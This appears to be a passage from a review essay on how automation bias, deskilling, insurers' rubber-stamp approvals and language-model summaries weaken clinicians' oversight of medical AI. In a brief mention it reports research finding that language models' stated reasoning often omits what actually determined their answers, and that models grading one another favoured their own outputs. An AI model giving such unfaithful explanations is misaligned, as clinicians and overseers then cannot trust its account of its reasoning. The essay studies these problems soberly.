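Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

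A moderate decline in an AI's accuracy is hard for a clinician to notice while using it. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, she disagrees with it on about 3 recordings in 10. If its accuracy falls to 60%, she disagrees on about 4 or 5 in 10, and the increase could easily be chance. At zero accuracy, she would disagree on about 7 or 8 in 10, which should be hard to miss. But she can't tell from the disagreement alone who is wrong, and she has just heard that the AI is 96% accurate.

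The participants seem to have blamed themselves. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were still as good. Noticing a disagreement was therefore not enough, because many participants lacked good grounds for doubting the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy may have contributed to this.

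The study is a laboratory test of one small task. Participants could not examine the patient, check other signs or order an ultrasound of the heart, any of which might have exposed the AI's mistakes. Nearly half had no professional experience, though experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so its result can't be attributed to either alone. A real fault would probably be subtler than an AI that is wrong every time, and a busy clinic has more distractions than a quiet room with headphones. Both differences would make errors harder to catch in practice.

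### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can make a wrong answer more persuasive by giving fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary advice from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the cases.

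Physicians offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss among physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

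This trial had no group without AI. It shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, which would be true even if they ignored every bad suggestion, because they would then have no help on those cases. The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but some of it may come from the lack of good advice.

Medical knowledge offers some protection against AI errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced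 radiologists about many mammograms that they would probably have rated correctly alone.

A clinician's confidence is a poor guide to whether she or the AI is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 40% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident when they used the software, whether or not it was correct. Mahdavi (2026) found that cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before they would disregard the AI's.

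Evidence from ordinary care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical test could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how the physicians would have handled a bad assessment.

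### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations of an AI's predictions could give doctors better grounds for doubting it, for example by showing that a program has diagnosed pneumonia from the wrong part of an X-ray. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, an improvement that could be chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

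Explanations can even make beginners less accurate, because someone who cannot yet read an X-ray can't tell a good explanation of it from a bad one. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned explanations to 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant benefit over having no explanation. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested showing the AI's verdict with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the AI. When the AI was wrong, this feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. When the AI was right, participants gained about 13 points.

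Case-by-case warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and six written cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

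The warnings use other models to detect some of the errors, which is sensible if those models make different mistakes. But people had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so either could have caused the gain.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were flawed, which made a red light unusually informative. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of flawed recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, it turns red 450 times, 400 of them correctly. If only 20 are flawed, it turns red 114 times, 16 of them correctly. Doctors might then learn to ignore it, as they do with sepsis alerts.

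Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants in the heart-sound study. In the last block, those who had to answer first scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With 24 people in each group, this isn't strong evidence that the method does harm, but the researchers had predicted the opposite result. Deciding first gives a doctor an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't give her a reason to prefer her own when the two differ.

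Hospitals still have reasons to ask clinicians to decide first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that doing so may preserve diagnostic skill, and it gives the hospital a record of clinicians' unaided accuracy.

The effect of training is less clear. The physicians in Pakistan were vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of it, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends that organisations test reviewers directly, by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. A few planted errors per doctor would give only a rough estimate. If a doctor caught 5 of 10, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If a hospital's reviewers together caught 50 of 100, the range for their overall rate would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%. The hospital would also need to make sure that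 no planted error reached a patient.

### Signing without looking

The doctors in these experiments were trying to get the answer right, but at American insurers a doctor's approval may be only a formality. When an insurer refuses to pay because a treatment is not medically necessary, a doctor usually has to sign the refusal.

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing off refusals in batches. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors refused the mismatches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. No doctor can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so the check failed because the doctors had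 no chance to notice errors.

Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology and not AI. It also said that the process mostly covered inexpensive tests and patients had already received the care. If so, the refusals left patients with bills but did not stop their treatment. The doctors' signatures still added almost nothing to the software's decision.

At UnitedHealth, the alleged failure was at the last step, acting on a doubt. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Under that target, an employee who saw that a frail patient needed another week could have little freedom to grant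 it. UnitedHealth says the program only guides care and does not make coverage decisions.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, since about nine in ten appealed refusals are overturned. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do presumably have unusually strong cases or determined families. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the program's error rate. It is better evidence that the insurer's own reviewers let some clear mistakes through.

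In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the breach of contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The next month, a federal judge in California let part of a similar case against Cigna proceed, in which the insurer had promised that a medical director would decide. Neither ruling settled whether the insurer had broken its promise.

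Legislators have responded by requiring a human decision. Since January 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare plans to consider each patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In September 2025, Texas banned automated systems from making such refusals, even in part.

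Physicians signed the refusals at Cigna, so requiring a physician's decision would not by itself have changed much there. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring the medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgement. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know what the director read and for how long.

### Losing a skill

Even a doctor with the time and authority to correct an AI needs the knowledge to work out the right answer. Deskilling means losing the ability to do this unaided by relying on a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

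Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for marking polyps in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

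The comparison is still between two periods, and more than the software changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors were hurrying, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The newer patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustments probably left some differences between the patients.

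Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. This is a further reason for caution, because a loss of unaided skill could explain the lower rate with AI only if the software failed to make up for it. Busier clinics or healthier patients would explain both declines. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors who had become used to AI performed worse without it. They suggest that randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made less vigilant.

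The decline may also have had little to do with dangerous growths. Doctors found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate in both periods, and they found cancers in 6 patients before and 8 after. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused without the software. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A change in attention might reverse quickly once the doctors knew about it.

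In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have moved their effort to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

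Two later studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

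| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the experienced doctors' results are still compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The two studies may not conflict if the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, as the steady rate of advanced adenomas suggests.

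A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their performance in examinations without AI did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study took place at one centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

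*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. This is possible, but the study did not assign patients at random, so patients more likely to have cancer may have been examined without AI. A randomised trial is needed before anyone concludes that the software makes doctors miss cancers.

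Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced colonoscopists, but they don't rule out a small one. They provide little evidence about diagnosis with a language model, where a doctor might hand over most of the reasoning and not just the search for abnormalities on a screen.

### Never learning it

A student who has always had AI may never acquire a skill that a doctor could lose and perhaps regain with practice. *AI In Dental Education* uses "never skilled" for someone who finishes training without learning to reason independently because AI repeatedly did the thinking for them. It blames courses that let students advance while their performance depends on AI.

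Studies like the Polish one cannot detect this problem, because these students have no earlier performance to compare. To detect it, researchers would have to train some students with AI and some without, then test both groups without it. The Norwegian trial provides only weak evidence of the problem. Its inexperienced doctors' adjusted detection rate was no better in the last phase than at the start, about 17 months earlier. They may have learned less than they would have without AI, but their rate did not rise significantly with time in any phase, so there may have been little to learn on this measure. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

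How well trainees learn with AI probably depends a great deal on what the AI does. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney with a robot while an AI system showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed the control group when the guidance was off. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* combined 12 randomised trials and found that AI-assisted training beat traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but made no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis. The trainees in the stitching study still had to make every stitch themselves, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis can avoid practising how to reach one.

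*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps have no access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. This would protect their learning, but some of their patients would be worse off. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about 8 more patients out of every 100 with AI than without it. A teaching hospital could prevent some of these missed polyps by showing the software's marks only to the supervisor, who could point out what the trainee had missed after the trainee had finished looking.

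## How general-purpose AI shifts power over medical analysis

Even a skilled clinician can lose control of the analysis if software selects what she reads. Narrow AI rarely has that much influence, because it answers one question about one image or set of readings. General-purpose AI can go through a patient's whole record, pick out what seems important and propose what to do.

### A score and a summary

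Suppose the 58-year-old woman had chemotherapy after her breast cancer operation. Two years later, she gets breathless climbing stairs and sees her family doctor in the same week as her yearly mammogram.

When narrow software gives a mammogram a low score, the radiologist can check the same image for a tumour herself, and she can find out how often the program misses cancers.

The family doctor's general-purpose system reads 300 pages of records, writes a one-page summary, suggests a diagnosis of asthma and drafts a plan for an inhaler. The summary mentions "chemotherapy, completed" but omits that one of the drugs was doxorubicin, which can weaken the heart, sometimes years later. That detail appears in a letter deep in the record. Every sentence in the summary is true, and asthma is a reasonable guess for anyone who has read only the summary. The doctor will notice the omission only if she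 finds the letter or asks which drugs the patient had.

| | Score on a mammogram | Summary, diagnosis and plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the software used | The image on the radiologist's screen | 300 pages, most of which the doctor has not read |
| Error rate | Sensitivity and specificity for one task | Changes with the task, the record and the wording of the request |
| Typical error | A missed tumour or a false alarm | A missing fact, a misleading emphasis or a weak inference |
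| How to check it | Look at the image again | Read the record, or question and examine the patient |

### An argument from policing

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this difference undermines the usual promise of human oversight. They write about the police, who might use a language model to summarise witness statements or sort reports about children at risk, but they expect the same problem in other public services.

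With a narrow tool, they argue, nobody asks the reviewer to repeat the machine's work. Its developers have measured how often it is wrong at a defined task, and the reviewer weighs its output against information the tool doesn't have. A general-purpose system writes the analysis the reviewer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the system, or work it out herself, which is the work the system was supposed to save. The promised savings are therefore "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

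Suppose the family doctor needs 12 minutes to read the breathless patient's record and 2 minutes to read the summary. If she reads only the summary, she saves 10 minutes but won't learn about the doxorubicin. If she reads both, she spends 14 minutes, 2 more than without the software. If she reads the summary and a randomly chosen half of the record, she saves 4 minutes and has an even chance of finding the letter.

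Relins and Birks are probably too generous to narrow AI. In the heart-sound study, doctors and students corrected only 58% of the errors made by a narrow tool that had failed completely. But those participants had the evidence in front of them and could have repeated the analysis by listening again, whereas the family doctor would have to read 300 pages.

### What checking costs

Some studies have found the trade-off that Relins and Birks describe. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the content, but the review took as long as before because they were responsible for every statement and had to check each one. In a pilot study of AI-written patient histories, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical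 Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough. The tool did not clearly reduce their mental effort.

Checking is much quicker when the reviewer already knows what happened. In *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, reviewing AI-drafted notes and billing documents took a median of 2 minutes, compared with 17 minutes to write them by hand. The study covered a single patient, so the exact saving means little. But a surgeon who operated this morning has already done the analysis, so she can check a draft note against her memory, and the software saves her the typing.

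The next doctor to read the note has no such memory. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a clinician in a rehabilitation unit who had received a well-written AI discharge summary. The summary listed the patient's drugs, which were already in the medication record, but left out the reasons the clinician needed. It did not explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or record whether the patient had had a seizure.

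Links from a summary to the original documents can make the summary easier to check. In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on linked summaries for patients with heart failure often finished reviewing the records faster, with no loss of accuracy. Doctors can check a linked statement in seconds, but links don't help them find a letter that the summary never mentions. The system in this study partly avoids that problem by answering a fixed list of questions about heart failure, so a doctor might notice that an answer is missing, although this helps only if somebody already suspects heart failure.

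*CARE* (2026) looks for omissions directly, marking sentences in the source that a summary may have wrongly left out. Clinicians working without its help picked out only about half of the sentences it marked, so either they were missing a lot or many of the marks were unimportant. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not clinicians saw the marks, based on another AI model's labels. Only three clinicians took part, so a larger study might find that the marks help.

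A medical test can also be an easy way to check a diagnosis. If the software had suggested heart damage, the doctor could have ordered an ultrasound of the heart without retracing how the software reached that conclusion. This is an important exception to Relins and Birks's argument, because a doctor can confirm a rare disease that she would never have thought of. But a test checks only a diagnosis that has already been proposed. A breathing test might count against asthma and lead the doctor to reread the record, but it would not show that the patient's heart was failing.

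Checking a random sample also saves time, but the hospital learns mostly about the system rather than about individual patients. Suppose a system writes 10,000 summaries a month and 5% of them leave out something important. At 12 minutes each, clinicians would need 2,000 hours to check them all but only 40 hours to check 200. If they found 10 faulty summaries in that sample, as expected, the hospital could estimate that the true rate was between about 2% and 9%, but the other 490 faulty summaries would still be in use.

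A second AI model could check every summary, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors, and the second catches 80% of those it would not have made itself. If the models share no weaknesses, 20 errors remain. If half of the errors come from a shared weakness, the second model catches only 40, and 60 remain.

In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), psychiatric clinicians checked timelines that a language model had built from patients' notes, and the researchers compared the clinicians' verdicts with a second model's. The two agreed well overall, but only about 4% of the events contained errors, and on those they agreed less. If the clinicians and the model had each marked 100 events as wrong, they would have had about 67 in common. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, report a less encouraging test in which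 five leading models interpreted a brain scan and then graded one another's answers. The models disagreed about what the scan showed and tended to favour their own answers. That test used only one scan, and interpreting images differs from checking text, so it is weak evidence of how often a second model would help with records.

All these comparisons assume that somebody would otherwise have read the record properly, which is often untrue. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated GP record, and a standard British GP appointment lasts 10 minutes. GPT-4's summaries scored slightly lower overall than the clinicians' (7.0 against 7.4 out of 10) but left out important information less often. A GP who would otherwise have skimmed the record for two minutes may know more about her patient after reading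 an AI summary, even though she can't verify the summary.

### Accuracy, bias, explanation and accountability

A discharge summary, unlike a mammogram score, can't be tested against a single right answer. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by AI. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and the total scores did not differ. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's. A hospital's preference for the physicians' summaries would therefore depend on whether it judged them by trust or by total score.

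Relins and Birks conclude that findings about general-purpose AI in one setting transfer poorly to another. They would treat any system built on a general-purpose model as general, even one packaged for a single task. This goes too far, because fixing the task makes part of the system measurable again. The *CliniCIRCA* clinicians could count errors in timelines because they had agreed what a correct timeline was. Measurement becomes harder when one model's output feeds into another. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* cites research in which AI agents that rarely invented facts alone did so at rates approaching 14% when chained together.

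Bias is also harder to measure in free text. A hospital can compare how often an early-warning score misses Black and White patients, but prejudice in a summary may lie in the choice of words. A model might write that one patient "refuses" his tablets and that another "is struggling to afford" hers, when the records describe the same behaviour. Relins and Birks cite work by Bai and colleagues showing that models can pass direct tests for prejudice but still associate race with crime in indirect tests, and that this affects their decisions. Hospitals can detect some of this bias by running the same record twice, changing only the patient's race, and comparing the resulting plans, but they would have to do so for each kind of task.

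General-purpose AI can give fluent reasons for anything it writes, so it appears to explain itself better than narrow AI does. But research by Turpin and colleagues, also cited by Relins and Birks, found that models' stated reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer. The family doctor's system may write that asthma is likely because the patient wheezed in March. The doctor can check whether the patient wheezed, which is useful whether or not the wheeze influenced the system. But she can't learn from the explanation when the system will wrongly suggest asthma again.

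Accountability depends on knowing what the machine contributed. If a radiologist overrules a score, the record can show the score and her decision. In the asthma case, the doctor signed a plan based on a summary that contained no false statement. The developer could deny that its product was defective, and the doctor could say that she had no reason to doubt it. Persuasive AI prose may make the problem worse. In experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments were about politics, though, and clinical summaries are not normally meant to change anyone's mind.

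Hospitals could try to limit general-purpose AI to low-stakes work, such as notes and summaries. Relins and Birks doubt that this is possible, because the stakes depend on who uses the output later. The summary that leaves out doxorubicin looks like routine paperwork, but the omission matters once another doctor relies on it to choose a treatment.

### Doctors and the selected record

Most physicians who use AI seem to use it for this supposedly low-stakes work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024, while 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The largest increase was in summaries of medical research and standards of care, from 13% to 39%. So AI increasingly selects both the facts a doctor sees about a patient and the evidence the doctor applies to them.

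The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI, but that figure includes 9% who were not sure what AI their practice offered. The share who said they used at least one kind of AI still rose substantially, from 38% in 2023 to 72%.

Doctors have always relied on information that other people selected, such as the details in a colleague's referral letter. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) explain that AI might differ from earlier tools because it does some of the interpreting, whereas a stethoscope brings the doctor a sound to interpret herself. They argue that a doctor deserves to be believed because she has mastered a method for finding out why something is true, and that AI, which finds statistical patterns, should remain her tool. The philosopher Alex London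 has objected that doctors also prescribe treatments that work for unknown reasons, such as lithium for mood disorders. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine keeps trying to fill such gaps in its knowledge, for example with randomised trials.

Their argument is about who should have authority. In practice, a doctor who has time to read only the software's summary has already handed over part of the analysis, even if hospital policy defines the software as a tool. She can still reject its suggestion, but she may never see the fact that would have made her reject it.

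Doctors could regain some control by deciding what the software selects. In *CliniCIRCA*, two clinicians specified what a psychiatric summary must keep, including the reason for admission and changes in medication, and so influenced what every later reader would see. The summaries were about a third shorter than the original notes, a reduction of roughly 600 words per admission. In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, adopting AI in their practice.

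### Vendors and managers

Vendors gain power because they control updates. A hospital can test a model in March and find that a new version behaves differently in June. Narrow software, such as a program that reads mammograms, changes too, but the hospital can run the new version on the mammograms it used before and compare the scores. With a general-purpose system, it would have to repeat the tests for every task. If doctors used the system for 20 tasks and the hospital checked 200 cases of each, at 12 minutes per case, every update would require 800 hours of clinicians' time. Four updates a year would occupy about two full-time clinicians.

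Few hospitals could afford that, so most would have to trust the vendor's own tests. They usually can't inspect the model either, because it runs on the vendor's computers. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, add that American rules let developers of AI devices agree some changes with the regulator in advance. This works for planned changes within known limits, but it suits a general-purpose model less well, because an update can change its behaviour in unplanned ways. Relins and Birks similarly argue that approval of one version gives no information about the next. Both arguments are based on how the technology works, and neither paper measures how often updates have harmed anyone.

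Managers and IT departments decide which AI system to buy, how to configure it and what to do with the time it saves. According to BioEdge's *Will AI make healthcare more human?* (2025), Rob Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley of Monash University expect AI, like earlier computer systems, to move power "away from frontline practitioners to those who manage and design the IT systems". They were reviewing *Deep Medicine*, in which the cardiologist Eric Topol argues that AI will give doctors more time for their patients. They also fear that demoralised doctors will be less able to demand better working conditions.

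Time is probably the most important factor. If AI saves the family doctor 10 minutes per record, she could use some of that time to check the summary or talk to the patient. But if her manager fills that time with more patients, she has only the two minutes it takes to read the summary, and the hospital has chosen speed over oversight even though no one told her to stop checking.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Radiologists who used software to detect blood clots came to read nearly twice as many scans a month, but the study did not establish that managers had demanded the increase, and the software was not general-purpose. *The Daily Dose* (2026), which did study general-purpose AI, asked users in a radiation oncology department how much time its daily summaries saved them. Their estimates totalled about 560 minutes a day but varied widely, and the summaries did not always reduce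 the time spent reading charts. A manager who gave everyone extra work based on the average saving would overload those who had saved no time.

### Patients with their own AI

Patients can now get their own analysis without asking a hospital. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. It found that 34% used chatbots for health, including 25% who used them to look for the cause of their symptoms and 20% who used them to understand lab results. The breathless patient could upload her old letters to a chatbot, which might flag the doxorubicin that her doctor's system left out.

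This can make patients more assertive. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident about asking a clinician questions. Some patients use AI instead of seeing a clinician. According to Gallup, 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information skipped a visit because of the answers they got, although only about a third of recent users said they trusted such information. Nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were necessary. In a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later saw or contacted a clinician.

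Doctors often don't know that a patient has consulted AI. In the AMA survey, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using it, while 30% believed most of their patients were probably using it. When patients bring AI advice, the doctor has another analysis to check. Robert Wachter told Scientific American that better-informed questions are generally good, but that he sometimes spends part of a 15-minute appointment correcting a chatbot's mistakes.

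*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a person with diabetes whose AI recommends more insulin based on glucose sensor data. The specialist advises against it because she knows about recent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that the sensor data did not capture. The patient then has two plausible recommendations and no easy way to judge between them. In this case the specialist is right because she knows more, but if a doctor has read only a summary, the AI could have more information and be right instead.

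Xie and colleagues also worry that patients who arrive with a detailed AI summary will get more of the doctor's attention than those who don't. The survey by Kikuchi and colleagues suggests that richer and younger patients might benefit most. In it, 48% of people with high incomes used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and only 17% of people aged 65 or over, who tend to need the most care, did so. However, Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 40% of people without health insurance used AI for health information, compared with 31% of those with it. Part of that gap may be because uninsured people tend to be younger, but a chatbot may also be the only adviser some of them can afford.

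Patients gain power over their doctors by using chatbots, but some of that power passes to the companies that run the chatbots. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. A small change in how readily ChatGPT tells people to see a doctor could affect more patients than any hospital's policy, and no clinician reviews the advice before patients read it.

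### Generalists and clinics without specialists

The same technology could give more power to clinicians who have little of it now. AMIE helped general cardiologists with diseases normally left to specialists, and AI Consult gave clinical officers in Nairobi a second opinion that many could not have got from a senior colleague. A family doctor with a good general-purpose system might keep patients she would otherwise have sent to a hospital, and so do more of the analysis herself. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who did not know the source rated AI's one-line patient summaries above physicians' for accuracy and completeness.

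Relins and Birks prefer a narrow tool wherever one can do the job, because developers can test it properly. In medicine, following this preference would leave many jobs without a tool. Toma and Yusupov estimate that covering all diagnoses in specialist detail would take 50,000 to 150,000 narrow programs, and that those cleared for use so far meet less than 1% of the need. The estimate depends heavily on how finely one divides diseases, and their more conservative count is 4,500 to 18,750. But even a few thousand programs would be too many for a rural clinic to buy and test, whereas it could use one general-purpose system for most of its patients.

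Relins and Birks also call for a pause in police use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it for each purpose. A similar pause in health care would harm patients more in places where no specialist is available to advise them instead. Mistakes are also easier to find in medicine than in policing, because a scan or the course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right.

Some claims that power is passing to machines are also premature. Nearly all of the 20 people interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* between August and December 2025 said that systems sold as "agentic", meaning able to carry out several steps towards a goal by themselves, still needed a person's approval. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so hospitals may now let them do more than the interviewees described.

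Approval protects a clinician's control best when she can see the result for herself. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulation, a treatment that sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted wires. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and she still reviewed the settings before they took effect. She knows what the settings are for and can watch how the patient responds. Another interviewee thought that in health care AI generally, "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". The family doctor has the same formal right to reject a summary, but without the letter about doxorubicin she has no particular reason to do so.

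## What keeping humans in charge requires in practice

The family doctor who signs the asthma plan has formal control but little chance of catching the mistake. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself make oversight meaningful. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say meaningful oversight requires a reviewer with enough knowledge of how the system works, enough time to check its output, the authority to reject its advice, and a practical way to change what happens.

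Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, lists the same conditions in more technical terms and calls the one about time "cognitive space". Cognitive space is a stricter requirement than scheduled time, because a nurse with three minutes and two ringing telephones does not have it.

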